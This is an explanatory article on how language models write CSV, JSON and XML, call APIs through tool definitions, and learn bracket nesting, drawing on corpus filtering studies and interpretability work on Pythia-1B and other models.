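# How language models write XML, CSV and JSON and use them to call APIs

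## Structured formats, APIs and tool calls

A large language model is a program that continues text. In chat products like ChatGPT, the text is prose for a person to read. The same models also write text for other programs, such as data files, web markup, configuration, and requests that tell other software to do something. The receiving program parses the text, which means it splits the text into parts by fixed rules, and it cannot infer what the writer meant. The text therefore has to be in a structured format, a notation with rules strict enough for a program to parse. The three most important formats here are CSV, JSON and XML.

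### One record, three notations

Take a shop's record of a customer, Dana Ortiz, who has two orders. In CSV (comma-separated values), a format that any spreadsheet program can export, the record looks like this:

```
customer_id,name,email,order_id,status
208,"Ortiz, Dana",dana@example.com,4471,packed
208,"Ortiz, Dana",dana@example.com,4482,shipped
```

The first line of a CSV file names the columns, and every later line is one row. The format has no other structure. A cell cannot hold a list, so a customer with two orders takes up two rows, and her name and address appear twice. CSV also has no types, so nothing in the file marks 4471 as a number.

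The name is in quotation marks because it contains a comma. Shafranovich (2005), in *Common Format and MIME Type for Comma-Separated Values (CSV) Files*, wrote down this rule and a handful of others from what most programs already did, and noted that no formal specification existed. Without the quotation marks, the row has six fields under five headings. A strict parser stops at that row. Arguably worse, a tolerant one may load it with the first name in the e-mail column and the e-mail address in the order number column.

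JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) can nest:

```
{
  "customer_id": 208,
  "name": "Ortiz, Dana",
  "email": "dana@example.com",
  "orders": [
    {"order_id": 4471, "status": "packed"},
    {"order_id": 4482, "status": "shipped"}
  ]
}
```

In JSON, curly brackets enclose an object, which is a set of names with values, and square brackets enclose an array, which is an ordered list. A value can be a string, a number, true, false, null, or another object or array, so the two orders can go inside the customer's object and her name appears only once. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) sets out the whole grammar in a few pages. It is easy to make errors, such as a comma after the last item, a missing closing curly bracket, single quotation marks around a string, True with a capital letter, a number with a leading zero, or a quotation mark inside a string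 without a backslash before it.

Whether such an error stops a program depends on the parser. Bray requires a parser to accept all correct JSON but also permits it to accept extensions. TC39, the committee that maintains JavaScript, publishes a stricter parallel standard, *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, under which a conforming program should not accept text that breaks the grammar. A trailing comma can therefore halt one program and be accepted by another, so any figure for how much of a model's JSON is correct depends a little on the parser used. Grammatical JSON can also cause trouble. If an object contains "status" twice, many programs keep the last value, some report an error, and Bray calls the outcome unpredictable.

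XML (Extensible Markup Language) comes from document publishing, and puts named tags around pieces of text:

```
<customer id="208">
  <name>Ortiz, Dana</name>
  <email>dana@example.com</email>
  <order id="4471" status="packed"/>
  <order id="4482" status="shipped"/>
  <note>Leave parcels with <person>Sam</person> next door.</note>
</customer>
```

Each pair of tags with its content is an element, and elements nest as JSON objects do. An opening tag can also carry attributes, such as the id here. XML is best at marking up running text, as in the note, where part of a sentence is marked as a person's name. In JSON, a programmer would have to split the sentence into a list of fragments, and CSV has no good way to do it. But plain XML has only text and elements, with no numbers or lists.

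XML parsers must be stricter. *Extensible Markup Language (XML) 1.0 (Fifth Edition)* (Bray, Paoli and colleagues, 2008) requires every closing tag to match the name in its opening tag exactly, including capitals, and every inner element to close before the outer one. The characters & and < need escape codes in ordinary text, so a customer name like "Ortiz & Sons" breaks the file if the writer leaves the & unescaped. Breaking any of these rules is what the standard calls a fatal error, and a parser that finds one must report it and stop passing on data in the normal way.

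### Tokens, and why a brace is a prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens rather than characters. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word or a few symbols, and each token has a number. In OpenAI's guide to its freely downloadable gpt-oss models, the line "2 + 2 = 4." corresponds to eight tokens: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13. Number 17 is the digit 2, so it appears twice.

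The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. This is called next-token prediction, and repeating it produces a whole page of output. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a vast collection of text. That collection includes novels, news, and a great deal of JSON, XML and program code.

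After writing `{"order_id": 4471`, a model could continue with a closing brace, a comma or another digit. It scores these candidates the same way it scores "Paris" and "Lyon" after "the capital of France is". The model has no built-in parser to track open braces, so any ability to keep count of them comes from training on text.

Small error rates also add up over a long output. If each token of a 200-token record had a hypothetical, independent 0.1 percent chance of breaking the syntax, about 18 percent of such records (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) would fail to parse. Prose, by contrast, is still readable with a wrong comma. Developers can prevent these syntax errors with constrained decoding, which removes every token that would break the format before the software picks one.

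### APIs and schemas

An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a piece of software accepts from other programs. The shop's order system might accept a web request to an address ending in `/orders/4471/cancel` and answer with a short piece of JSON that gives the order's new status. It accepts perhaps a few dozen other requests, and every request must be written exactly as the documentation specifies. A request ending in `/orders/4471/stop` gets an error code back, even though a human clerk would understand it.

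Programs that exchange data also need to agree on what the data must contain. A schema is a formal description of the required structure, including the fields, their types and how they are nested. Schemas for JSON are usually written in JSON Schema, a language that itself uses JSON. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for the internet's standards body, describes a schema as a list of rules that determine which JSON documents are permitted. A validator is a program that checks a document against these rules.

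Under the draft, validation may depend only on the schema and the document. A schema can require order_id to be a whole number, but it cannot establish that order 4471 exists or belongs to the person asking. Output is therefore valid if it parses and satisfies its schema, even if the information in it is false.

### "Cancel order 4471"

Now suppose that the shop puts a chat assistant on its website, and a customer types "cancel order 4471".

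The shop's developers have prepared for this with a tool definition. A tool is a function or API operation that the developers tell the model it may request, and the definition gives the tool's name, a description and a schema for its parameters. In the form that OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, prescribes, it could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "cancel_order",
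  "description": "Cancel an order that has not yet shipped.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "Number of the order to cancel"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The program behind the chat window sends the model this definition and the customer's message, both as text. OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, in a syntax its models were trained on, and charges for them as input. The model doesn't receive the tool's code, so OpenAI suggests that developers ask whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the information given to the model.

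The model then continues the text as usual. After a request to cancel an order and a description of a tool that cancels orders, a likely continuation is a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and supplies its arguments (the values for its parameters). Here the name is `cancel_order` and the arguments are `{"order_id": 4471}`. In the raw output of gpt-oss, a header before the JSON names the tool, and a special token, number 200012, follows the closing brace. When that token appears, the program running the model stops generating text and handles the call.

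At this point the order is unchanged, and the program holds only a string of characters. It parses the string, looks up cancel_order among the tools it offers and checks the arguments against the schema. If the developers were careful, it also checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and has not left the warehouse, which the schema cannot verify. Then the program sends the request to the order system's API and gets a response such as `{"order_id": 4471, "status": "cancelled"}`.

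The program adds this answer to the conversation as text, with a label that links it to the call. It then sends the definition, the customer's message, the call and the result to the model for a second run. This time, the model continues the text with a sentence telling the customer that order 4471 is cancelled.

A request like "cancel everything that hasn't shipped" takes one call to list the orders and then one or more calls to cancel them. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this as a loop. As long as the model's response ends in a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and runs the model again. A model that runs in such a loop and uses each result to choose its next step is an agent.

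"The model never runs anything on its own," according to the guide. A separate program reads the model's text and acts on it, even when the developer has written no code for the tool. Anthropic's servers run web search and a few other tools, and a single request can trigger several searches before the developer's program receives a response.

A model writes a tool call as text, and a separate program has to recognise the call and run it. A developer describes a failure of this arrangement in *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a post on the support forum of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. The developer's agent worked well on questions that needed a couple of tool calls. On questions that needed about five or more, a call would at some point come through in its raw form, and the surrounding software treated it as the final answer and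 ended the run. This is only one person's report, and the developer had not found the cause after weeks of trying.

The opposite failure, a valid tool call with a wrong value, does more harm. Suppose a customer asks to cancel order 4471 and the model writes 4417. In a conversation, the customer can spot the mistake and object before anyone acts. In a tool call, the wrong number is still valid JSON that satisfies the schema, and if the customer also has an order 4417, it passes the check that the order belongs to them. The program may cancel that order within a fraction of a second. The customer finds out afterwards, if the model's closing message mentions the number at all.

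Developers can add a button that asks a person to confirm a call before it runs, though this makes the system somewhat less convenient. They can also give the model fewer chances to make mistakes. OpenAI advises against having a model fill in an argument that the program already knows. For example, if the customer opened the chat by clicking on order 4471, the program can supply the number itself, and the tool needs no `order_id` argument.

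### From generated markup to agents

OpenAI opened access to its model GPT-3 in mid-2020, and developers soon found that it could write text that programs can read. That July, Sharif Shameem posted a demonstration in which he described a page layout in English and GPT-3 returned JSX, a mixture of JavaScript and XML-like tags, that would produce it. These early demonstrations mostly generated code for display, and the model's output was not yet used to call other companies' software.

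That changed in 2023. In March, OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which let the model send requests to the APIs of outside services, including Expedia and Instacart. On June 13, OpenAI made this possible for any developer, as announced in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). Willison (2023) summarised the process that day in a blog entry titled *OpenAI*. In his account, a developer sends a schema for one or more functions, the model may return JSON naming one to call, and the developer's code runs it and passes back the result. The cancel_order example still works that way three years later.

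Models can now call more tools, and those tools can do more. OpenAI suggests offering a model fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, as a soft limit. Its models from GPT-5.4 onwards can search a larger set of tools and load the ones they need, and many developers connect tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic publishes ready-made definitions for tools that edit files, operate a desktop or browser, and run shell commands. It reports that Claude calls these more reliably than custom equivalents because it was trained on them. A wrong argument to cancel_order can at worst cancel the wrong order, but a wrong argument to the shell tool can do more damage because the computer executes it as a command.

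## What training text teaches: T5's missing braces and the code-mixture experiments

If a model learns to write JSON from its training text, a model trained on text without curly brackets should be bad at it. Google built such a model, T5 (short for Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer), in 2019. T5 reads one piece of text and writes another, such as a translation or a summary. Its developers wanted to train it on clean English.

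### C4 and the curly bracket

In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that also supplies the text of each page with the markup removed. This text comes to around 20 terabytes a month. They report that most of it was not natural language and consisted largely of menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish, with some source code mixed in.

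The T5 team cleaned its web text with simple rules. They kept a line only if it had at least three words and ended in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark. They discarded pages with fewer than five sentences. They also discarded every page with a curly bracket, on the grounds that the character is common in programming languages and does not occur in natural text. The remaining 750 gigabytes or so became C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus.

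If a tutorial page displayed all three versions of the shop's customer record, these rules would remove them all. The JSON version contains curly brackets, so they would discard the whole page, including any good English prose around the example. On a page without JSON, the punctuation rule would still remove the CSV rows, which end in "status", "packed" and "shipped", and the XML lines, which all end in an angle bracket.

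The rules also affected T5's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens that the model can read and write. Raffel and colleagues built the 32,000-token vocabulary by running a program over a sample of text with ten parts English from C4 and one part each of German, French and Romanian. The program could only pick up characters that occurred in the sample, and the English part had no curly brackets left.

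Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) encountered the consequence when they adapted T5's design to program code in *CodeT5*. They report that T5's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, turned curly brackets into unknown tokens, which are placeholders for anything the vocabulary lacks. T5 would therefore receive the arguments `{"order_id": 4471}` with the same placeholder at each end, and it would have no token for writing either bracket. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, can't fix this while the vocabulary stays the same. Wang and colleagues built a new tokenizer for CodeT5.

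The origin of T5's vocabulary strongly suggests, but does not prove, that C4's bracket rule caused the gap. Because T5 lacked the characters, its case doesn't show whether it could have learned the grammar. To find out how much format skill depends on training text, researchers need models that can write the symbols and have seen different amounts of them.

### Corpora that keep machine-readable text

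Later collections kept much more of what C4 threw away. The Pile (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), an 825-gibibyte collection from the research group EleutherAI, combines 22 sources. Files from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, make up 7.6 percent of the mixture. Scientific papers in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting, make up another 9 percent.

They added GitHub because GPT-3 could already write plausible code, even though its training data included no dataset gathered specifically for code. The web-page layouts it wrote for developers in July 2020 presumably drew on code that happened to appear on ordinary web pages. Much of this code remained after extraction and cleaning. Gao and colleagues found a lot of HTML and CSS (the language for styling web pages) among the thousand most frequent 13-item sequences in Common Crawl, and mangled HTML escape codes appeared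 hundreds of thousands of times.

Gao and colleagues also print two random samples from each source. One GitHub sample is C++ code that converts a mail server's settings into JSON, and the other is an HTML template with a row of buttons. Two samples are too few to estimate proportions, but they show a typical way these formats appear in training data, next to the programs that produce and read them.

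Code also takes more tokens than prose. GPT-2's tokenizer needs 0.44 tokens per byte for The Pile's GitHub files and 0.23 for its general web text, so a page of code takes nearly twice as many predictions as a page of prose of the same length.

The Stack is a much larger collection of GitHub files. BigCode, a collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released it in 2022 for training models to write code. The first release, described in *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022), held 3.1 terabytes in 30 languages. HTML took up almost a quarter of it, more than any other language. JSON, XML, YAML (an indented format common in configuration files) and CSV were not among the 30.

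### Why large data files get cut

A later release of The Stack did include JSON and YAML, and BigCode used it to train a model called StarCoder. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) explain in *StarCoder* that files in these two formats consist of data far more often than other files do, and that they wanted to remove most of the data files. A configuration file is short and full of meaningful names, but a file of map coordinates can run to many megabytes of the same pattern of digits, commas and brackets. A model learns little about JSON from such a file after the first page, though training on each further page takes just as much computation.

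Li and colleagues kept only JSON files that had between 50 and 5,000 characters, more than half of them letters. This removed about 70 percent of the JSON files but 98 percent of the volume, so the removed files were on average about 20 times as large as those kept.

The rule is crude, since formatting alone can change the result. The shop's JSON record is about 47 percent letters if spaces and line breaks count as characters, so it would fail. Without the indentation and optional spaces, the same record is about 58 percent letters and would pass.

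For HTML, Li and colleagues required visible text to make up at least a fifth of the file, which removes pages that are nearly all tags and links. They also found XML in files whose extensions suggested something else, including more than half of the .sld files. They discarded any file with an XML declaration near the top, except in XSLT, which itself uses XML syntax.

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) lists amounts by language for one small part of *The Stack v2*, the second version of the collection. This part contains the files that programmers proposed to change in pull requests (requests to merge an edit into a project). The amounts give a sense of how often programmers edit data files and markup in ordinary work.

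| Collection | Format | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack, first release | HTML | 746 GB, or 279 GB without near-duplicates | Kocetkov and colleagues |
| StarCoder's training data | HTML | 147 GB before filtering, 29 GB after | Li and colleagues |
| StarCoder's training data | JSON | Filters removed about 98% of the volume | Li and colleagues |
| StarCoder's training data | YAML | Filters removed about 90% of the volume | Li and colleagues |
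| Pull-request files for StarCoder2 | JSON | 4.13 GB | *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* |
| Pull-request files for StarCoder2 | YAML | 3.1 GB | *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* |
| Pull-request files for StarCoder2 | XML | 2.55 GB | *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* |
| Pull-request files for StarCoder2 | HTML | 2.31 GB | *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* |

The newest version, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* (2026), is far larger and still leaves out big data files. Its description lists 43.9 billion files from 224 million projects. The crawler skipped the contents of any file over 5 megabytes. The release also omits the contents of 14.8 billion text files, including some data files, because the detection software could not identify their language.

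Hugging Face filtered the version for training further, dropping, among other things, files with fewer than 25 percent letters and files with any line over 1,000 characters. Programs often write JSON as one long line to save space, and the line-length filter removes any such file over 1,000 characters. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the training version has about 4.9 trillion tokens, compared with roughly 200 billion for the first Stack.

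All this plausibly gives models less practice with long, deeply nested JSON than with short examples, which matters because small error rates add up over long outputs. The article also points out that a crawl from 2025 contains a lot of code that AI models wrote or helped to write, so newer models are partly learning their formatting habits from older ones.

### Earlier tests with HTML and with moving objects

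We can't tell from these amounts what a model learns from the text. Some indirect results came before anyone systematically varied the amount of code.

Gur and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned language models on web page tasks, such as identifying what a page element is for. On that task, models with ordinary pre-training were 12 percent more accurate than models trained only on the task's own data. The models based on T5 did best, which Gur and colleagues attributed to T5's architecture. This result counts slightly against the idea that models learn to handle a format from text in that format, since T5 was pre-trained on web pages with the markup stripped out. But the study compared pre-training with no pre-training, so it doesn't show whether T5 would have done better still if those pages had kept their tags.

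In 2024 Kim and colleagues reported that models with more code in their pre-training were better at entity tracking, which means tracking the state of things as a text describes changes to them. The result makes sense, because following a program requires something similar as the values of its variables change line by line. However, they compared ready-made models, which makes the cause hard to isolate. Code Llama, for instance, is Llama 2 with additional training on code, so if it does better, the reason may be the code or just the extra training.

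### The code-mixture experiments

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, got around this by training their own models from scratch. Each model had 374 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They took prose from C4, whose filters had already removed most code, and code from a cleaned version of The Pile's GitHub files. They mixed the two in different proportions and trained five models on each mixture, each from a different random starting point.

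Petty and colleagues trained models on two series of mixtures. In the series they call competitive, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, of which between 0 and 90 percent were code, so a model with 90 percent code saw only about 13 billion tokens of English. In the additive series, every model trained on the full 132 billion tokens of English plus added code, which made up as much as half of the total. With a code share of m, the total was 132/(1 − m) billion tokens, which is 264 billion at m = 0.5. Because more training helps by itself, they also trained models on the same totals of English alone.

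They then fine-tuned the models to turn English sentences into a logical notation. In the simpler of two versions, "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" becomes:

```
eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))
```

The output has named slots, values and nesting, as JSON does, though it is a different format. The test sentences combined familiar words and phrases in ways that the fine-tuning examples had not. Each sentence had one correct answer, and every token had to match it.

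Models with more code in their pre-training generally did better. In the simpler notation, the gain was largest on sentences with a familiar kind of phrase in an unfamiliar position. Petty and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results, and the line rises by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code in the competitive series and by 16.5 in the additive one. No additive model had more than 50 percent code, so the gain across the range they tested is closer to 8 points. On these sentences, the additive models also beat prose-only models that had the same amount of training. In the harder notation, accuracy on these sentences stayed near zero whatever the mixture.

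With more code in their training data, the models got better at choosing which word goes in which slot. Fewer bracket errors don't explain the improvement, even though code is full of matching brackets. Petty and colleagues counted how many outputs had balanced parentheses and found that more code made almost no difference to the balance, or made it slightly worse, in every condition except one, where the fitted line rose by 4.9 points.

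Every group of models, including those with no code in pre-training, scored 100 percent on new sentences of the same kind as the fine-tuning examples, so the experiment does not show that code in pre-training teaches a model to write well-formed output. Fine-tuning was apparently enough to teach the notation. Round brackets are also common in English prose, and C4 keeps them, so no model had to learn them from scratch, as T5 did with curly brackets. The test sentences were about things like hedgehogs and cakes, so the result may not carry over to tool calls. If it does, code would help more with matching values to the right parameters than with closing the final brace.

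The extra code also made the models worse at turning active English sentences into passive ones, at recognising what a speaker implied, and at answering general-knowledge questions such as how many legs a horse has. This happened in the additive series too, where every model was trained on the same amount of English, so a shortage of English can't be the whole explanation. Arithmetic generally improved with code, but in the competitive series it peaked at 40 to 50 percent code and then tended to decline.

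Petty and colleagues also looked for an overall effect across BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, after excluding those about code. They conclude that code helps on the whole, though their statistics support a weaker claim. On multiple-choice tasks in the competitive series, more code increased the spread of results and strengthened the largest gains, but the average change was not statistically significant.

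The biggest reason for caution is the models' small size, since abilities like following instructions only appear in much larger ones. Petty and colleagues note that Aryabumi and colleagues, working at the same time, came to similar conclusions, including worse performance on natural-language tasks above 25 percent code, but those models were also small, with up to about 2.8 billion parameters. The design also treats code as a single category. To learn what JSON in particular contributes, researchers would have to remove the JSON, keep the other code, and count how often the model's JSON fails to parse.

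### Models with unpublished data

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run that experiment on GPT or Claude, because the companies do not publish their training data. These models write JSON fluently, and it's reasonable to infer that their pre-training data contained a great deal of it. But both companies also train their models on tool calls after pre-training, and we can't tell from the finished model's behaviour how much of the fluency comes from each stage.

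*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint, points out that the documentation for C4, The Pile and several newer open collections does not report how much structural markup the text contains. Developers differ a lot in how much markup they keep. Meta removed all Markdown symbols (a light notation for headings and lists) from the web text for Llama 3 because they harmed performance, but took care to preserve the structure of pages with mathematics and code. More recent collections contain many PDFs that other AI models have converted into text with Markdown headings. In one such part of Dolma 3, an open collection, 74 percent of documents contain markup.

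Freeburg also tested headings on five models. Deleting a heading made the prose after it harder to predict, but writing the same heading in a different notation made no measurable difference. Models reading prose seem to need some sign that a new part begins, whatever the exact symbol. But a model writing JSON has to produce the right bracket in the right place.

Researchers can look inside a model and trace how it closes a bracket when both the model and its training text are public. They can do this with Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI trained on The Pile and released in full.

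## How Pythia-1B learned to close brackets

Software that writes nested data must track which brackets it has opened. At the end of Dana Ortiz's second order in the shop's JSON record, it must write a curly bracket to close the order, a square bracket to close the list of orders, and another curly bracket to close the customer. XML requires the same tracking for named tags, but CSV doesn't because its rows don't nest.

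### Dyck languages and the stack

Without its names and values, the shop's JSON record looks like this:

```
{ [ { } { } ] }
```

A Dyck language is a set of correctly nested bracket strings. Dyck(k, D) contains every such string that uses k types of bracket and never has more than D brackets open at once, so the shop's record belongs to Dyck(2, 3). A Dyck language captures the nesting in JSON but leaves out much of the other detail, such as commas and quotation marks. Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved in 1963 that every language with a context-free grammar, the kind that describes JSON, can be produced by selecting the strings in a Dyck language that fit a simpler pattern and then relabelling their symbols.

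Programmers handle nesting with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at its end. For each opening bracket, the program adds that bracket to the end of the stack, and for each closing bracket, it removes the last entry. The last entry therefore always determines which closing bracket is allowed next. For the shop's record, the stack develops like this:

| Step | Bracket | Stack afterwards | Closing bracket allowed next |
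|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `{` | `{` | `}` |
| 2 | `[` | `{ [` | `]` |
| 3 | `{` | `{ [ {` | `}` |
| 4 | `}` | `{ [` | `]` |
| 5 | `{` | `{ [ {` | `}` |
| 6 | `}` | `{ [` | `]` |
| 7 | `]` | `{` | `}` |
| 8 | `}` | empty | none |

After step 6, two brackets are open. A count would show that two closing brackets are missing, but the stack also shows which must come first. The stack doesn't show whether to close a bracket yet, because the record could just as well continue with another opening bracket for a third order.

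### Looking for a stack in Pythia-1B

Pythia-1B has about a billion parameters and, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and each of its 16 layers adds something to that list. A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads compute how much weight to give each earlier token, then copy information from those tokens to the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works only on the current token's list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each layer has eight heads and one MLP, so Pythia-1B has 144 components in total.

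In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) looked for the components of Pythia-1B that act as a stack. They needed a well-understood mechanism to test a mathematical theory of training, and chose bracket matching because the correct stack can be computed at every position. They gave the model random strings with two or four bracket types, each preceded by the word "Brackets:", and checked its prediction wherever a closing bracket came next.

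To find which components were involved, the researchers switched off each of the model's 144 in turn by setting its output to zero. They also started with components switched off and restored them one by one until the model recovered 80 percent of the original margin between the scores of the correct closing bracket and a wrong one. After further tests, they assigned 26 components to a five-stage circuit.

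The circuit starts in layer 0, which encodes the current bracket. This layer's MLP receives only the current token, so it works as a lookup table, while the eight attention heads add information about earlier brackets.

The MLPs of layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 then update the stack, which they write into the token's numbers as a sum. The sum has two terms for each of six levels, one for whether the level is occupied and one for the type of bracket there. With four bracket types, each level takes one number for occupancy and three for type, so the six levels take 24 numbers.

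Five attention heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 copy the required bracket type from opening brackets earlier in the string. The head in layer 14 finds the matching opening bracket by its position, but the bracket's type also matters a good deal. Ji and colleagues replaced the information this head uses to find the bracket with the corresponding information from a different type of bracket at the same position in another string. The head's attention to that position fell by about 65 percent.

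The MLP of layer 11 maps the bracket type to its closing bracket, for example `[` to `]`. The MLPs of layers 13 to 15 shape the final prediction, but on average they push it away from the right answer. For each of the three, removing the part of its output that distinguishes between closing brackets made the model 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points more accurate.

A network can carry information that it never uses, so Ji and colleagues tested whether the model uses the stack. They removed the 24 stack directions from the output of the eight components that write them and left the rest of that output alone. On 384 new strings, accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4 percent to 14.8 percent. When they removed the same number of random directions, it stayed between 58.4 and 62.6 percent. This is good evidence that the model relies on these directions to close brackets.

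The five stages are still a simplification of what the model does. When Ji and colleagues restricted the circuit's outputs to the directions they had identified, the margin for the right bracket fell to 76 percent of its original value, so about a quarter of it depends on something they had not identified. The model also seems to store the stack imprecisely. A simple decoder working from layer 5 identified the bottom bracket of the stack 79 percent of the time but the fourth only 50 percent of the time, though some of the errors may come from the decoder.

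### Why the accuracy is only 0.595

On longer strings with four bracket types, the fully trained model predicted the correct closing bracket at only 59.5 percent of the 5,475 positions tested. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which can still be valid because a string can open a new bracket before closing the last one. The model's top prediction was an opening bracket at 31.0 percent of positions, a wrong closing bracket at 6.0 percent, and some other token at 3.5 percent.

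An opening bracket was legal at 89 percent of the positions, so illegal predictions can account for at most 11 of those 31 points. The remaining points, at least 20, are for legal continuations. The test counts these as errors because the random string happened to close a bracket there, which the model had no way to foresee.

Ji and colleagues also compared the scores of only the four closing brackets, which is a fairer test of whether the model tracks the stack. The correct bracket scored highest at 86.0 percent of positions. The model still got about one closing bracket in seven wrong, which is far too many for a data file.

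The model did better on more natural text, getting 83.6 percent of closing brackets right. Removing the stack directions lowered this to 58.2 percent, a smaller drop than on the random strings, presumably because ordinary text offers other clues about what to close. But this check covered only 177 positions, and Ji and colleagues had worked out the circuit using only random strings.

### How the skill developed

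EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, which are copies of the model saved from before the first training step to step 143,000. Ji and colleagues report that the model gradually learned to match brackets, but only partly. They also traced some of the components of this ability.

Before the model had any training, a linear formula could predict the current nesting depth from layer 2 with an R² of 0.864, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. An untrained model can't match brackets, so this information was present but unused. But with two bracket types, the R² for the distance back to the bracket that needs closing rose from 0.034 at the start to 0.558 by step 2,000 and 0.684 at the end, so the model learned much of this early.

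The components that contributed most also changed during training. In layer 7, head 4 contributed most at step 1,000, head 5 at step 3,000 and head 2 at the end. By step 32,000, switching off head 4 or head 5 improved the result.

Something similar happened in layer 0. At step 32,000, switching off all eight heads together reduced the margin for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the effects of switching them off one at a time added up to only 0.08, apparently because the heads were redundant. By the end of training, the figures were 1.56 and 1.33, so individual heads mattered much more. Training kept rearranging the circuit, but the full model's margin was practically the same at both points.

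### A circuit that counts by averaging

Pythia-1B is hard to understand because each of its components is involved in many tasks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) instead trained small models on Python code and made them easy to understand by forcing most of their weights, the numbers that connect parts of the network, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. They examined the models on 20 simple tasks, including choosing between `]` to close a list and `]]` to close a nested list.

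Pythia-1B uses a small circuit to choose between `]` and `]]`. The model marks every opening square bracket. An attention head in layer 2 then gives nearly equal weight to all earlier tokens, so its output is the average of these marks, which is roughly the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. A head in layer 4 applies a threshold to this average, and the model writes `]]` if the average is above the threshold and `]` if it is below.

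The average number of opening brackets per token is a poor substitute for a count because it also depends on the length of the list. A nested list with two opening brackets in its first 10 tokens has an average of 0.2 at that point, but the average drops to 0.05 if the list runs to 40 tokens without another opening bracket. A flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens also has an average of 0.05, so the circuit can't distinguish the two.

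Gao and colleagues used this to make the model fail in two ways. They put unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list, which raised the average, and the model closed the list with two brackets. They also made nested lists very long, which lowered the average, and the model closed them with only one. Ordinary models of similar ability, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, also failed on very long lists. The evidence from ordinary models doesn't cover the unmatched brackets.

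The long-list failure is more worrying for data files, since a list of several hundred orders is a normal export. A larger model may well count in a better way. If it doesn't, its record of which brackets are open fades as the text grows, which adds to the risk from small error rates that accumulate token by token.

This circuit also does less than the one in Pythia-1B. It handles only square brackets, so it doesn't need to track bracket types, and it could not close the shop's record with `]` and then `}`.

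### When unreliable components drown out reliable ones

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied seven ordinary models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They asked each model to finish lines of Python like this one:

```
#print the string 123
print(str(str(str(123
```

The right continuation is four closing parentheses. All seven models have separate single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so a model must get the whole number right in one prediction. With one or two parentheses to close, every model was right at least 99 percent of the time. With three or four, the results varied wildly:

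| Model | Three parentheses correct | Four parentheses correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four GPT-2 models, did worst on three parentheses, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. CodeLlama did far better than Llama 2 on four parentheses, either because its extra training included code or just because it had more training.

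Rai and colleagues found that failing models usually had components that got the answer right. In a transformer, the final score of a token is roughly the sum of what each component adds to it. The researchers calculated how much each attention head and MLP neuron added to the scores of the four parenthesis tokens, and how often it favoured the correct one. They treated a component as sound if it was right at least 70 percent of the time for more than one number of parentheses.

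Few components passed, including only seven of CodeLlama's 1,024 attention heads. One of those heads was right almost every time for all four numbers of parentheses, making it more accurate than the complete model, which averaged 96 percent. Most other components were reliable for at most one number, and they tended to raise the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one. For example, one CodeLlama neuron raises the score of three parentheses whenever it raises the score of four.

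The correct token can then score lower than a wrong one. Suppose two reliable heads each add 3 points to the correct token, the one for four parentheses, while 20 unreliable components each add half a point to the token for three. The wrong token wins by 10 points to 6, even though the model contains a mechanism that works. The last three MLPs in Pythia-1B may have a milder form of this effect, since the model closed brackets more accurately without their contribution.

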